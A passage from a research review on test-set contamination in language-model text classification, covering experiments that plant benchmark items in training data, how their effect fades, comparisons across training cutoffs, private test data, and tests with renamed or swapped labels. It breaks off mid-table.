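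*Evaluating the fairness of task-adaptive pretraining on unlabeled test data* (Dubey, 2024) reports a similar comparison on 25 classification datasets, including AG News. Dubey first trained BERT and GPT-2 on 50 to 500 unlabelled texts, either the test texts or others from the same dataset, and then on 50 or 100 labelled examples of the task. Depending on the set-up, training on the other texts raised average accuracy by 2.2 to 6.3 points compared with using the labelled examples alone. Average accuracy with the test texts differed from that with the other texts by −0.4 to +0.5 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

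Dubey got the same result in a zero-shot test of Mistral 7B, a 2023 model with about 7 billion parameters. This time the training texts were full prompts with the category names but no answers. Training on the test prompts rather than on other prompts raised accuracy on 12 datasets and lowered it on 13, and none of the gains was statistically significant. Some of these datasets may already have been in Mistral's original training data, which could have hidden a small effect.

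Dubey also ran a published contamination detector on the Mistral model that had trained on unlabelled AG News test texts. The detector indicated contamination (p = 0.015), although the model's AG News score was not inflated. Evidence of contamination is therefore not enough to show that a score is inflated. GPT-4's completions suggest that it memorised AG News stories, but its score on them may not be inflated.

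Small experiments on this question are unreliable. Dubey repeated each comparison at least 20 times with different samples. A researcher who took only one sample from each dataset would have had about an even chance of finding a "significant" effect, in one direction or the other. This is another reason not to read much into the SST-2 ranking.

Dubey doesn't conclude that text exposure is harmless. If training on a benchmark's own texts raises a model's score there by several points but helps little elsewhere, the score overestimates how well the model will do on other texts, even if it has never seen the test items. A model trained on thousands of unlabelled AG News stories could have such an advantage over one that wasn't.

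Labels make a clearer difference in larger models. In *CoreEval*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned eight open models with 6 to 14 billion parameters on the test sets of five classification tasks, including emotion, irony and stance. Macro-F1 rose when the fine-tuning data included the labels, but mostly did not when it contained only the texts. This is close to a worst case, because models tested right after fine-tuning have little chance to forget the test items.

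Machine translation shows the same pattern, with the reference translation serving as the label. In *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025) planted source sentences, their translations or both. Planting both raised scores by up to 30 points on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with the reference translation. Planting only one usually had a smaller and less consistent effect. Full pairs inflated scores 2.5 times as much in an 8-billion-parameter model as in a 1-billion-parameter model.

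### How exposure fades

Models usually train on more data between seeing benchmark answers and being tested on them. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) studied the effect of this further training in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* They planted some questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks in the training data, between 4 and 144 times each, and held out 10,000 others. Each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, an amount that researchers call "Chinchilla-optimal" after the model whose developers recommended it.

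| Model size | Never planted | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million parameters | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 96.5% |
| 1.6 billion parameters | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 95.4% |

Four copies added about 6 points to the small model's accuracy and 16 to the large one's. The large model had been 48 points short of a perfect score, so it gained a third of what was possible. For a model that already gets 86% of AG News right, a third of the remaining 14 points would be less than 5 points.

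Bordt and colleagues then planted the questions early in a much longer run, between 20 and 40 tokens per parameter into the small model's training. After another 100 tokens per parameter of fresh text, the model was no more accurate on questions it had seen 144 times than on new ones. Some of the effect remained when the later training repeated the same 100 million tokens instead of using fresh text.

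*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeats this experiment and also finds that the effect fades, but with 144 copies, a statistically significant effect remained after the same amount of further training. The smallest number of copies also left a significant effect, while the numbers in between did not, so some of these differences may be noise.

In a larger test, Bordt and colleagues gave OLMo-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model, four copies of each question from four benchmarks partway through its training. Its accuracy rose by 17 points on average. After 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain was gone, though about 2 points remained on two of the benchmarks.

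Part of the reason for the fading is weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all of a model's parameters slightly at every training step. If λ is the strength of the decay and γ the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, the share of an early update that survives n later steps is

w = (1 − γ₁λ) × (1 − γ₂λ) × … × (1 − γₙλ)

With a constant learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, each step keeps 99.997% of an earlier update, so about 5% is left after 100,000 steps. In Bordt and colleagues' small model, the effect of the planted questions faded even faster. If the same holds for large models, the formula underestimates how much they have forgotten. Bordt and colleagues estimate that Llama 3 405B, a Meta model from 2024, has forgotten the first 10% of its training data, so a benchmark that appeared in the remaining 90% could still have left a trace.

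The timing of exposure matters in other experiments too. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, planting items in the training data of one model in each pair. In separate runs with the smaller size, items planted only in the first quarter of training left no measurable memory, while items planted only in the last quarter were remembered better than items spread over the whole run. *Gaperon* (2025), which presents a set of English-French models, reports that deliberately leaking entire test sets late in training had a substantial effect on the scores, but describes such heavy leakage as unlikely in ordinary training data.

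A model may still remember test data after its score has returned to normal. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) trained Qwen and Gemma models with up to 4 billion parameters on 25 billion tokens, planting five copies of a mathematics test and a programming test in the first 2 billion. By the end, the contaminated models had almost no advantage over clean ones. They then trained both groups further on the benchmarks' separate training questions, and the contaminated models pulled ahead again, in most cases by 2 to 4 points. The error bars don't cover variation between training runs, so gaps this small are uncertain.

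The result fits Magar and Schwartz's finding that early copies had little effect on the fill-in test but a large effect after fine-tuning. It also matters for old classification datasets, because some developers include the training portions of these datasets late in training. A model could be trained on the AG News test labels in a web crawl, lose any visible advantage from them, and regain some of it when it is later trained on other AG News stories.

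### From small models to present ones

The results of all these experiments depend on the form in which the answer appeared in the training data. Wei and colleagues planted WinoGrande, a set of sentences with a blank and two candidate words, either as completed sentences or as multiple-choice questions. When they planted the multiple-choice form and tested the completed sentences, more copies made the model less accurate, and it did worse than on items that were not in its training data. Similarly, a web page that lists AG News stories with numeric labels might be little help to a model that has to answer with a letter.

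Larger models may be better at reusing an answer they saw in a different form. Bordt and colleagues point to earlier work in which a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters gained over 20 points after training on reworded test questions. They planted only exact copies because they expected their models to be too small to benefit from reworded ones. Results from small models may therefore underestimate the effect of summaries, translations and reformatted copies of a popular dataset.

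Results from tests that require long answers don't transfer well to classification. In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) planted the test set of MATH, a collection of competition problems, in the training data of models with up to 344 million parameters. With ten copies or fewer, the models solved almost none of the problems, and their scores jumped only at about 100 copies. By contrast, four copies were enough to help Bordt and colleagues' smallest model choose an answer from a list.

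Answer length probably explains much of this difference. If a model picks each next token of a memorised solution with 99% probability, it has less than a 2% chance of reproducing 400 tokens exactly. A classification answer is only one token, so even a faint memory may be enough to change the model's choice between Business and Sci/Tech.

Longer training should have the opposite effect, because it dilutes a stray copy of a test item. Llama 3 70B was trained on more than ten times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of text, and many small models exceed that multiple. But copies of a popular dataset turn up throughout a web crawl, and Bordt and colleagues found that repetitions had the strongest effect when they were spread evenly through training. Wei and colleagues also found that their larger models memorised items from fewer copies. Experiments on models with at most 8 billion parameters can't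 show which of these opposing effects is stronger in a model many times that size.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) reports that current base models (models that have not yet gone through the later training stages) can reproduce complete questions and reference answers from some benchmarks, even when these are absent from the prompt. Nobody planted those items, so the study can't show how many copies the models had seen or how much the copies raised their scores. Still, the finding makes it unsafe to assume that a long training run has erased a test set.

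A developer could measure the effect by planting some test items in the training data and keeping a record of them. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (2026) tries this in a simulation with the Hubble models. It estimates the inflation from about 4,000 items with known exposure, then corrects scores on separate sets of 500 questions, 30% of them contaminated. The Hubble model without planted items provides the true score for comparison. Outsiders can't use this method on a finished model, because the items have to be planted during training.

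## Datasets from before and after the training cutoff

Researchers who can't plant test items in a model's training data can compare its scores on datasets published before and after the training cutoff. A model can't have memorised a dataset that didn't exist when its developers collected the training data, so much better scores on the older datasets are a reason to suspect contamination. This comparison is a recency check. It works even on closed models, as long as the developer has stated a cutoff. But older and newer datasets also differ in other ways:

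old score − new score = effect of exposure + difference in difficulty + effect of unfamiliar language and facts

A recency check measures only the total, so to draw conclusions about contamination, researchers have to show that the last two terms are small or estimate them separately.

### Twelve models and sixteen datasets

Li and Flanigan (2024) ran an early check of this kind in *Task Contamination*. They tested five of OpenAI's GPT-3 models and seven open models with about 7 billion parameters, all released between 2020 and 2023, on 16 classification datasets published between 2009 and 2023. They argue that if a model's training data contains worked examples of a task, its score on that task is no longer zero-shot, even if the data doesn't include the test set.

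Li and Flanigan paired 12 models with 16 datasets, giving 192 pairs. The dataset came out before the model's training cutoff in 136 pairs and after it in 56. For each pair, they asked only whether the model beat the majority baseline. They chose this yes-or-no criterion over average accuracy so that a few datasets with very large differences wouldn't dominate the result.

In the zero-shot scores Li and Flanigan published, the models beat the baseline in 67 of the 136 older pairs (49%) but in only 7 of the 56 newer ones (12.5%). The difference was significant at the 99% level in a Mann–Whitney test, which compares two groups by rank. The result held when they counted only the pairs where the model's lead over the baseline was significant at 99%, and when they put labelled examples in the prompt.

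These tests overstate the certainty because they treat the pairs as independent. No model beat the baseline zero-shot on CREPE, which covers questions that rest on a false assumption, or on NLI4Wills, which covers the validity of statements in legal wills. Those two datasets account for 20 of the 49 failures among the newer pairs. The four models with the earliest cutoffs also make up half of the newer pairs but only about a quarter of the older ones, so the newer group contains a larger share of weak models. To account for this imbalance, Li and Flanigan compared older and newer datasets within each model, and the difference was still significant at the 95% level.

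They name two caveats. The first is that newer datasets may simply be harder. To test this, they removed some tasks known to be difficult for language models, then trained conventional classifiers on the remaining datasets and measured their accuracy. Release date explained almost none of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.001). This check is useful, but it doesn't measure how hard a dataset is from a prompt alone, which can be hard even when the dataset is easy for a trained classifier, as with AG News.

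The second caveat is that a dataset can leak before its official release. The task in FOMC, a 2023 collection of sentences from the US central bank, is to judge whether each sentence points towards tighter or looser monetary policy. The dataset came out after the training cutoffs of all five GPT-3 models, yet four of them beat the baseline. Its creators had tested GPT-3 models on it before publishing it, and Li and Flanigan suspect that OpenAI may have used the data from those tests to update its models.

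### Whether the cutoff explains the gap

If exposure causes the gap, a model should do worse on datasets released after its own training cutoff than on those released before it. Five of the open models (OPT, BLOOM, LLaMA, Alpaca and Vicuna) have cutoffs late enough to test this, because some of the 2021 and 2022 datasets were released before those cutoffs.

| Datasets | Pairs | Above the majority baseline, zero-shot |
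|---|---|---|
| Published by 2019 | 45 | 22 |
| Published in 2021 or 2022, before the cutoff | 19 | 0 |
| Published after the cutoff | 16 | 0 |

For these models, the break comes between 2019 and 2021, before the cutoff. The newer datasets may be harder to do from a prompt alone. Another explanation, which fits contamination better, is that datasets take years to spread across the web, so the training data would contain few copies of one published shortly before the cutoff. The scores don't show which explanation is right. OpenAI's later models fit the simple contamination explanation better, since GPT-3.5 and its immediate predecessor beat the baseline on all three 2021 datasets, which came out before their cutoffs.

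Some of the failures have little to do with understanding the text. The original GPT-3 scored 0.3% on SST-2 without examples and 91.7% with them. Random guessing gives 50%, so without examples the model must rarely have answered in a form that counted. Several open models scored under 5% on tasks with two or three labels, probably for the same reason. When the prompt included examples, the five models in the table beat the baseline in 8 of the 19 pairs in the middle row and 4 of the 16 in the last. A majority-baseline test therefore partly measures whether a model has learned to answer such questions, which it can do through exposure to old benchmarks or in other ways.

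Li and Flanigan also searched training data for examples of the tasks and read the matches. They could do this for Alpaca and Vicuna, versions of LLaMA that other researchers trained further on small, public sets of instructions. In Alpaca's set they found 8 examples of SST-2's task and 4 of a task on metaphors in headlines. In Vicuna's they found about 30 examples of each of three inference tasks, in which a model judges whether one text follows from or answers another. These three counts may overlap, because they used the same search term for all three tasks. On the five tasks with examples, the models beat the original LLaMA by 7 to 15 points, or 10 on average. On tasks where the search found no examples, they scored about 2 points lower than LLaMA on average.

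This is better evidence than the dates because it compares models built on the same base. It suggests that a few dozen examples at the end of training can matter, even if none is a test item. The evidence is still noisy, since Alpaca gained 24 points on CREPE and Vicuna lost 23 on another dataset even though the search found no examples in either case.

The study's most quoted result is that models rarely beat the majority baseline on uncontaminated tasks. Li and Flanigan took the 56 newer pairs and removed five in which the model could write an example of the task when asked. In the remaining 51, only one model beat the baseline significantly. But the examples didn't have to match anything in the dataset, so a model could fail this test by understanding the task well enough to invent one. All five removed pairs involve the later GPT-3 models, the strongest in the study, so removing them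 makes the remaining results look worse.

The result describes only models from 2020 to 2023. *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification* (Laskar, Fu and TN, 2026) tested current models on private customer calls, which are unlikely to be in anyone's training data. Claude Haiku 5.5 sorted the calls by purpose with a macro-F1 of 82%. There are 30 possible purposes, so a program that always gives the same one can't score above about 3% if all of them occur in the test. Current models can clearly classify text they have never seen, but it is uncertain how many points prior exposure to a benchmark adds to their scores.

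### New datasets with old texts

A dataset can contain texts much older than its release date. HWU64 is a set of requests to a home assistant, sorted into 64 intents. MASSIVE, a multilingual dataset from 2023, is built from a collection that shares its English texts with HWU64. Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, found 614 of HWU64's 1,076 test texts in MASSIVE, 582 of them word for word. Someone who compared scores on older and newer datasets, with MASSIVE as the newer one, would be testing partly on old texts.

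Iqbal and colleagues rescored each system on the 462 texts that don't appear in MASSIVE, and every system did worse. The table shows macro-F1 for two zero-shot models and two classifiers trained on HWU64. Each system chose from 21 or 22 of the 64 intents.

| System | All 1,076 texts | 462 texts not in MASSIVE | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev, zero-shot | 90.8% | 88.3% | 2.5 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B, zero-shot | 88.4% | 85.7% | 2.7 points |
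| DeBERTa, trained | 93.9% | 90.4% | 3.5 points |
| Word-counting classifier, trained | 90.0% | 84.1% | 5.9 points |

Iqbal and colleagues conclude that the shared texts are easier for every system. The word-counting classifier lost the most, although it learned only from HWU64's training texts, after the researchers had removed duplicates of the test texts. Without the last two rows, the results would suggest that Jev and Qwen had memorised texts from MASSIVE. The exact losses are uncertain because the smaller set has only about seven texts per intent.

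Removing the overlap tests only whether the extra copies in MASSIVE helped the models. HWU64 itself was public long before these models, so all 1,076 texts could have been in their training data.

The method is still useful in other cases. Researchers can use a system that can't have been contaminated to estimate the difference in difficulty between the older and newer datasets, then subtract it from the gap in a language model's scores. The estimate is rough, because a text that is hard for a program that counts words may be easy for a language model.

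Developers can check for overlap more thoroughly, because they have their own training data. Stekel (2026), in *Joint or Per-Option?*, trained a family of small classifiers called Crivo and then compared the training data with two public benchmark collections. A dataset counted as unseen only if it met two conditions:

- None of the training data came from the same dataset or the same body of text.
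- Fewer than 0.5% of the test items overlapped with a training text. An overlap was an exact match of at least five words, or a training text that contained at least 80% of the item's eight-word sequences.

By this rule, only 4 of the 22 datasets in Aarab's BTZSC were unseen, compared with 145 of the 209 tasks in the other collection, System1-Arena. For 12 of the BTZSC datasets, the training data included examples from the same source but hardly any of the test items. Checking only for copied test items would not have flagged these datasets, even though the model could have learned their label schemes from the training examples.

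Across all 209 tasks, two of the Crivo models beat a much larger zero-shot classifier by 4.9 and 5.9 percentage points, but on the 145 unseen tasks, Stekel claims only that they are at least on par with it. The audit covers only the data used to train Crivo, not the data used earlier to pretrain the underlying encoders.

Texts can also overlap by chance. Iqbal and colleagues found 96 of CLINC150's 4,500 test requests in other public datasets, but most were short and ordinary, such as "what time is it in dallas". Many people could have written that independently. A strict rule will throw out some harmless items like this one, while a loose rule will miss reworded copies.

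### Cutoffs that don't mean what they seem to

The model's training cutoff, the other date in a recency check, can also mislead. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) estimated models' cutoffs separately for different sources in the training data by testing the models on successive versions of the same material. These effective cutoffs often differed drastically from the ones developers reported, and one model could have different cutoffs for different sources.

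Suppose a developer reports a cutoff of June, but the model's copy of a website is two years older. A dataset published on that site a year before that cutoff would count as old in a recency check, although the model has never seen it there. Conversely, if the model is also trained on data from after its stated cutoff, a dataset may count as new although the model has seen it. Both errors put some datasets in the wrong group, which makes the exposed and unexposed groups more alike and can hide real contamination.

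Asking a model about recent events gives an independent estimate of its training cutoff. *LLMLagBench* (2025), which uses events of known date, reports that Grok-4 answered accurately about events from the beginning of 2021 until late 2024. For later events, its accuracy dropped and it refused far more often. Refusals are hard to interpret because developers may train a model to decline all questions about events after its declared cutoff, even those it could answer correctly. But Grok-4's accuracy dropped at the same point as its refusals rose, so its actual cutoff is probably close to late 2024.

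Even an accurate estimate of this kind covers only news. A developer can add a classification dataset late in training without teaching the model anything about recent events. Nimble-9B, an open model that Iqbal and colleagues tested, shows how much such data can affect scores. One release was trained on 2,676 synthetic examples and got a macro-F1 of 87.2% on TREC. A later release, whose training data included 500 public TREC questions, got 96.3%. The releases may differ in other ways, but training on the dataset's own questions is the obvious explanation for the higher score.

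New texts can also be hard for a model because they are new. A headline from after the cutoff may mention a company or politician absent from the training data, and the meaning of a category may have changed since then. Both would lower the score on the new data and make the score on the old data look inflated. Some researchers combine new data with altered names to separate these effects.

### The same questions three years later

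Researchers can avoid differences between datasets by keeping the test items fixed and changing the model. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, did this with 18 tasks from a study by Ziems and colleagues, who had tested GPT-4 and other models in 2023. Ibrahim and Zaki used the same 7,977 test items, gave the language models the same prompts plus one line asking for a confidence rating, and compared their results with the published ones.

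The best 2026 model beat the 2023 GPT-4 on 16 of the 18 tasks. The table shows macro-F1 scores on five of them and includes RoBERTa, which Ziems and colleagues trained on labelled examples of each task.

| Task | Random guessing | GPT-4 (2023) | Best 2026 model | Trained RoBERTa (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figurative language | 25.0% | 17.5% | 92.5% | 99.2% |
| Misinformation | 50.0% | 26.9% | 83.9% | 81.6% |
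| Humour | 49.5% | 61.3% | 69.3% | 73.1% |
| Stance | 33.3% | 76.0% | 75.8% | 36.1% |
| Empathy | 33.3% | 6.4% | 31.4% | 71.6% |

GPT-4 scored 17.5% on figurative language, which is below random guessing, so the rise to 92.5% does not by itself show that newer models understand far more or have memorised the test. GPT-4 scored below chance on seven of the 18 tasks, and the median gain on those by 2026 was 56 points, compared with 8 points on the other 11. A low starting score leaves more room to improve, but it doesn't explain why GPT-4 scored below chance.

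GPT-4's answers on some tasks were probably often unusable. On a balanced task with two labels, always giving the same label gets a macro-F1 of 33.3%. GPT-4 got 26.9% on misinformation and 21.2% on a task about changes in word meaning. To score that low with valid answers, it would have had to be wrong much more often than right. It more likely gave many answers that the scoring program couldn't match to a label. If so, a good part of the progress since 2023 comes from models answering in the requested form.

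Contamination could account for some of the rest. Ziems and colleagues made their prompts and test sets public, so later models may have been trained on the same items in nearly the same format. Ibrahim and Zaki say they can't rule this out, since all the tasks are older than the models. Rerunning the old items shows that scores rose, but better understanding, better formatting and memorised answers would all raise them.

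The newer models score lower than they should if they had memorised most of the labels. The trained RoBERTa still beats the best of them on 9 of the 17 tasks for which Ziems and colleagues published its score. The clearest case is the empathy task, which is to rate how much empathy a reply in a mental-health forum shows. No 2026 model did better than random guessing on it, while RoBERTa reached 71.6%. Jev assigned at least 90% confidence to its answers on 78% of the items, but only 38% of those answers were right. The labels seem to follow an annotation convention that RoBERTa learned from labelled examples and that the prompt doesn't convey. The result also shows that a test set can be public for years without the models learning its answers.

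### Private test data

The surest way to avoid contamination is to test on data that has never been public. Laskar and colleagues at Dialpad, which sells phone and contact-centre software, used the company's internal data to test 22 models without examples or further training. Qwen3.8-27B had the highest average accuracy over the six classification tasks, at 78.6%, and Jev averaged 75.5%.

| Task | Items | Possible answers | Best model | Jev | Qwen3.8-27B |
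|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome of a call | 524 | 30 | 55.2% | 52.7% | 55.2% |
| Purpose of a call | 173 | 30 | 82.7% | 79.8% | 76.9% |
| Did the call meet a quality standard? | 1,036 | 2 | 88.1% | 86.6% | 88.1% |
| Did the agent carry out a given step? | 2,938 | 2 | 87.5% | 87.1% | 87.2% |
| Customer's intent | 762 | 4 to 21 | 86.1% | 78.7% | 85.4% |
| Article that answers the question | 485 | 4 | 79.0% | 68.2% | 79.0% |

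Deußer and colleagues found Jev slightly ahead of Qwen on AG News, SST-2 and Banking77, but Qwen is ahead on the private data. Its lead comes from the last two rows, where the right answer is sometimes "none of these". On the four tasks about whole calls, the two models are almost level on average, at 76.5% and 76.8%. This suggests that the order reversed for some reason other than Jev having memorised the public datasets, although memorisation would be expected to reverse it too.

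Jev found the correct intent for 92.1% of the customer requests that matched one on the list, and Qwen for 86.4%. When a request matched none of them, Jev recognised this only 21.5% of the time, compared with 81.3% for Qwen. AG News and Banking77 can't reveal this weakness because every item in them has a correct category on the list. The reversal is therefore better evidence of what the old datasets fail to test than of whether Jev has seen them.

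Because the data is private, nobody outside the company can inspect the items or repeat the test. The customer requests in the intent task are synthetic, so they may be tidier than what real customers write. The purpose task has 173 calls, so an accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about 6 points either way. Laskar and colleagues also didn't run the models on a matching public dataset, so we can't tell from their scores how many points contamination adds to a score on AG News.

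Private data may also not stay private, because testing a hosted model means sending the test items to its provider. Li and Flanigan think FOMC may have reached OpenAI this way before the dataset was released. Whether this can happen again depends on the provider's terms and whether it follows them.

Keeping the data private also doesn't improve the labels. For the four tasks about whole calls, Laskar and colleagues used labels already stored in the company's systems, and nobody has documented where those labels came from. On the outcome of a call, 14 of the 22 models scored between 50.6% and 55.2%, though they range from a small open model to commercial ones from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. As with AG News, similar scores this far below 100% suggest that many of the labels depend on something in neither the transcript nor the prompt, although the models could all be misreading nearly half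 of the calls.

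## Renamed and swapped labels in sentiment, inference and political coding

Testing a model on new or private data prevents it from using memorised answers, but changing the texts also changes the difficulty of the task. In an altered-label test, researchers keep the old texts but rename the categories or swap their names, state the new rule in the prompt and run the benchmark again. If a model gets a review right only because it has memorised the label "negative" for that review, it should get it wrong once "negative" is no longer the right answer.

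### One review under four sets of labels

Take an invented sentence from a film review: "By the second hour I was counting the ceiling tiles." Its gold label is negative. A researcher could ask for the label in four ways:

- With the usual names, the options are "positive" and "negative".
- With synonyms, they are "favourable" and "unfavourable".
- With codes, they are K and M. The prompt states that K means the reviewer liked the film and M that the reviewer disliked it.
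- With swapped names, they are "positive" and "negative" again, but the prompt states that "positive" here means the reviewer disliked the film and "negative" that the reviewer liked it.

In the swapped version, the right answer is "positive" because scoring follows the stated rule. The table shows how three simplified models would answer.

| Labels | Follows the stated rule | Follows the ordinary meaning of the names | Repeats a memorised label |
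|---|---|---|---|
| Usual names | negative | negative | negative |
| Synonyms | unfavourable | unfavourable | no usable answer |
| Codes | M | a guess | no usable answer |
| Swapped names | positive | negative (wrong) | negative (wrong) |

When the labels in a two-label task are swapped, a model that always follows their usual meanings gets right only the items it previously got wrong, so a score of 95% becomes 5%. If the new rule merely confused the model, the score would be about 50%.

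Real models fall somewhere in between. If a is a model's accuracy with the usual names, and r is the share of items on which it follows the rule instead of the names, then on a two-label task

swapped score = r × a + (1 − r) × (1 − a)

A model that scores 95% with the usual names and 50% with swapped ones would be following the rule on half of the items.

The swapped version can't distinguish a model that relies on the usual meanings of the label names from one that repeats memorised labels, because both give the same wrong answer. Synonyms could distinguish them, but only if the model has memorised the label word itself. It may instead have memorised that the review was bad. If it also follows the stated rule, it can translate that verdict into "unfavourable", M or "positive", so its memory helps in all four versions.

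### From flipped examples to written rules

In some earlier tests, the model had to work out the new rule itself. In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (2023), Jerry Wei and colleagues flipped the labels on the examples in the prompt. *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free* (Sun, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that smaller models tended to keep to the ordinary meaning of the label words, while larger ones were better at overriding it. It also cites a 2025 study, *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, in which eight models with 1 to 12 billion parameters never adopted the inverted meanings on any of eight tasks.

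In these tests, which were not zero-shot, the model also had to work out from the examples that the labels were flipped. A model that keeps answering "negative" may have failed at that step. Later researchers removed this problem by stating the rule in the prompt.

### Political events and a codebook

Political scientists already write such rules in a codebook, which defines each category and settles doubtful cases before they label news stories. Two codebooks can define the same word differently. The Crowd Counting Consortium, a project that records protests in the United States, includes rallies in support of a person or issue, while another widely used scheme excludes gatherings in support of a person or policy from its protest category. A model that relies on the ordinary meaning of "protest" will label a story the same way under both.

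In *Codebook LLMs*, Halterman and Keith (2024) tested whether small open models follow the codebook's definition of a label or the label's ordinary meaning. They put the whole codebook in the prompt, including its definitions, clarifications and any examples. The table gives weighted F1, which is the average of the categories' F1 scores, weighted by category size. The last column shows Mistral-7B's scores after Halterman and Keith trained it on thousands of labelled items.

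| Dataset | Categories | Majority baseline | Llama-8B, zero-shot | Mistral-7B, zero-shot | Mistral-7B, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFRS: political violence in Pakistan | 12 | 0.16 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| CCC: protests in the United States | 8 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Manifestos: statements by political parties | 142 | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.38 |

Two tests on BFRS altered the category labels. The first replaced names such as RIOT and ASSASSINATION with LABEL_1, LABEL_2 and so on. The second shuffled the original names, so that each one stood above another category's definition. Both models did worse in each test, although the definitions still contained everything needed to sort the stories.

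Memorised labels are an unlikely explanation. BFRS was not available online, and Halterman and Keith got it directly from its makers. The texts are short summaries that the annotators wrote themselves, so they would not be in a model's training data even if the original newspaper stories were.

Another of their tests suggests weak rule-following. They added a note to a category's definition saying that the category doesn't apply if the document discusses an elephant, and they added a sentence supporting elephants to the document. The model should reject the category only when both additions are present, so it had to answer correctly in all four combinations. Both models did poorly, even though the categories had their usual names.

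Some of the loss may also come from a general sensitivity to changes in the prompt. Every model that Halterman and Keith tested changed some of its answers when they changed only the order of the categories. An altered-label test therefore needs a control that changes the prompt by about as much but keeps the meaning of the label names.

When Halterman and Keith read Mistral-7B's answers and explanations, they found that it was matching words instead of applying the codebook's definitions. It labelled a story that mentions a rally in its first sentence as RALLY, but the codebook's definition called for DEMONSTRATION. It suggested the welfare category for a promise of financial support to poor students, with education as an alternative, although the welfare definition excludes education. Training on labelled examples raised the scores, but models trained on one codebook did poorly on the others,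 apparently because they had learned one dataset's conventions and not how to apply a codebook.

### Whether a definition changes the answer

A model could ignore definitions when they conflict with the label names and still use them when the two agree. Peskine, Korenčić and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Definitions Matter* by having GPT-3.5 decide whether each of 823 tweets mentioned each of nine conspiracy theories about COVID-19. The model is unlikely to have memorised the labels, because its training data ended in September 2021 and the test set became public only in early 2023.

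| What GPT-3.5 received | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the theory only | 0.331 | 0.852 | 0.440 |
| With a definition GPT-3.5 had written from examples | 0.371 | 0.831 | 0.485 |
| With the definition from the annotators' guidelines | 0.464 | 0.823 | 0.555 |

The annotators' definitions mainly raised precision. GPT-3.5 applied categories far too widely when given only a name, such as "Behaviour Control" or "Fake Virus", and more narrowly when also given the definition. A classifier trained on labelled tweets still did much better, with an F1 of 0.810.

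Peskine and colleagues then tested whether GPT-3.5 was applying the definitions. They had it write five definitions of each theory from different samples of tweets, 45 in all. Definitions closer in meaning to the annotators' own tended to produce higher F1 scores (correlation 0.39), and pairs of similar definitions tended to produce similar answers (0.41). Definition length made almost no difference.

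The correlations are weaker evidence than the scores because they pool nine theories. A theory that is easy to describe may also be easy to spot in a tweet, which would produce a correlation even if GPT-3.5 had ignored the definitions. Peskine and colleagues allow for other explanations too. But F1 rose by more than a quarter when they added the annotators' definitions and changed nothing else in the task.

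In one of Halterman and Keith's comparisons, which used a BFRS codebook already stripped of most of its detail, Mistral-7B did better with the label names alone than with names and one-sentence definitions. The two models differ, and so do the label names. Names such as "riot" and "assassination" already give a model most of the information it needs.

### Letters in place of names

Benchmarks often use letters in place of label names for convenience, as Aarab's BTZSC does. Cook and Song (2026), in *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers*, tested the effect of such substitutions on eleven open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using Banking77, CLINC150, 20 Newsgroups, the five-grade SST-5 and FEVER, a fact-checking dataset. Replacing the full labels with single-token codes lowered accuracy by 3 to 6 percentage points on average. The models' confidence separated right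 answers from wrong ones about as well as it did with the full labels.

This is a milder change than the generic labels of Halterman and Keith. If K stands for "very positive", the ordinary name is still in the prompt, and the model only has to convert its answer into a letter. It can make mistakes in the conversion, and earlier work that Cook and Song cite found that language models choose some option letters more often than others regardless of the question. A model that had memorised label words would also score lower, since those words are no longer possible answers. All five datasets are old and public, so the average alone can't show how much conversion errors, letter bias and memorisation each contribute.

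Renaming labels doesn't always lower scores. In *SALSA*, Berdichevsky, Nahum-Gefen and Ben Zaken (2025) tested Llama 3.3 70B with two kinds of prompt. One let the model write its answer freely, and the other gave each label a one-token code, with the program reading the probabilities of the codes.

| Task | Free answer | One-token code |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | 86.3% | 90.6% |
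| MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) | 77.0% | 76.4% |

Reading probabilities also prevents answers that the program can't interpret, and this improvement could have hidden a small loss from the codes. Berdichevsky and colleagues also report that training the model on the task makes it less sensitive to the choice of code, so the choice does matter for an untrained model.

A drop of a few points after a switch to letters is therefore ordinary and no reason to suspect memorisation. Scores from two studies may also differ by several points only because one used letters.

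### Names against definitions in decision models

Jev and similar models take a name and a written definition for each option and return a probability for each. Users have good reason to assume that the definition determines the model's choice, but few researchers have checked. Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2026), in *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models*, cite an audit of the first 28 papers on these models. Testing whether renaming the options changes the decision was applicable to 27 of the papers, and one had done it.

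Sun and colleagues tested Jev and two open models that share its interface, Laya and Open-Jev. The questions concern business decisions, such as whether a security alert is genuine or whether an invoice matches the order. Each offers two named options, each with its own definition. In the swapped version, the option named "yes" might have the definition "No human attention is warranted." The table shows how often each model chose a different definition after the swap, which a model that followed the definitions would never do.

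| Names of the two options | Laya | Open-Jev | Jev |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes / no | 76.9% | 19.5% | 32.5% |
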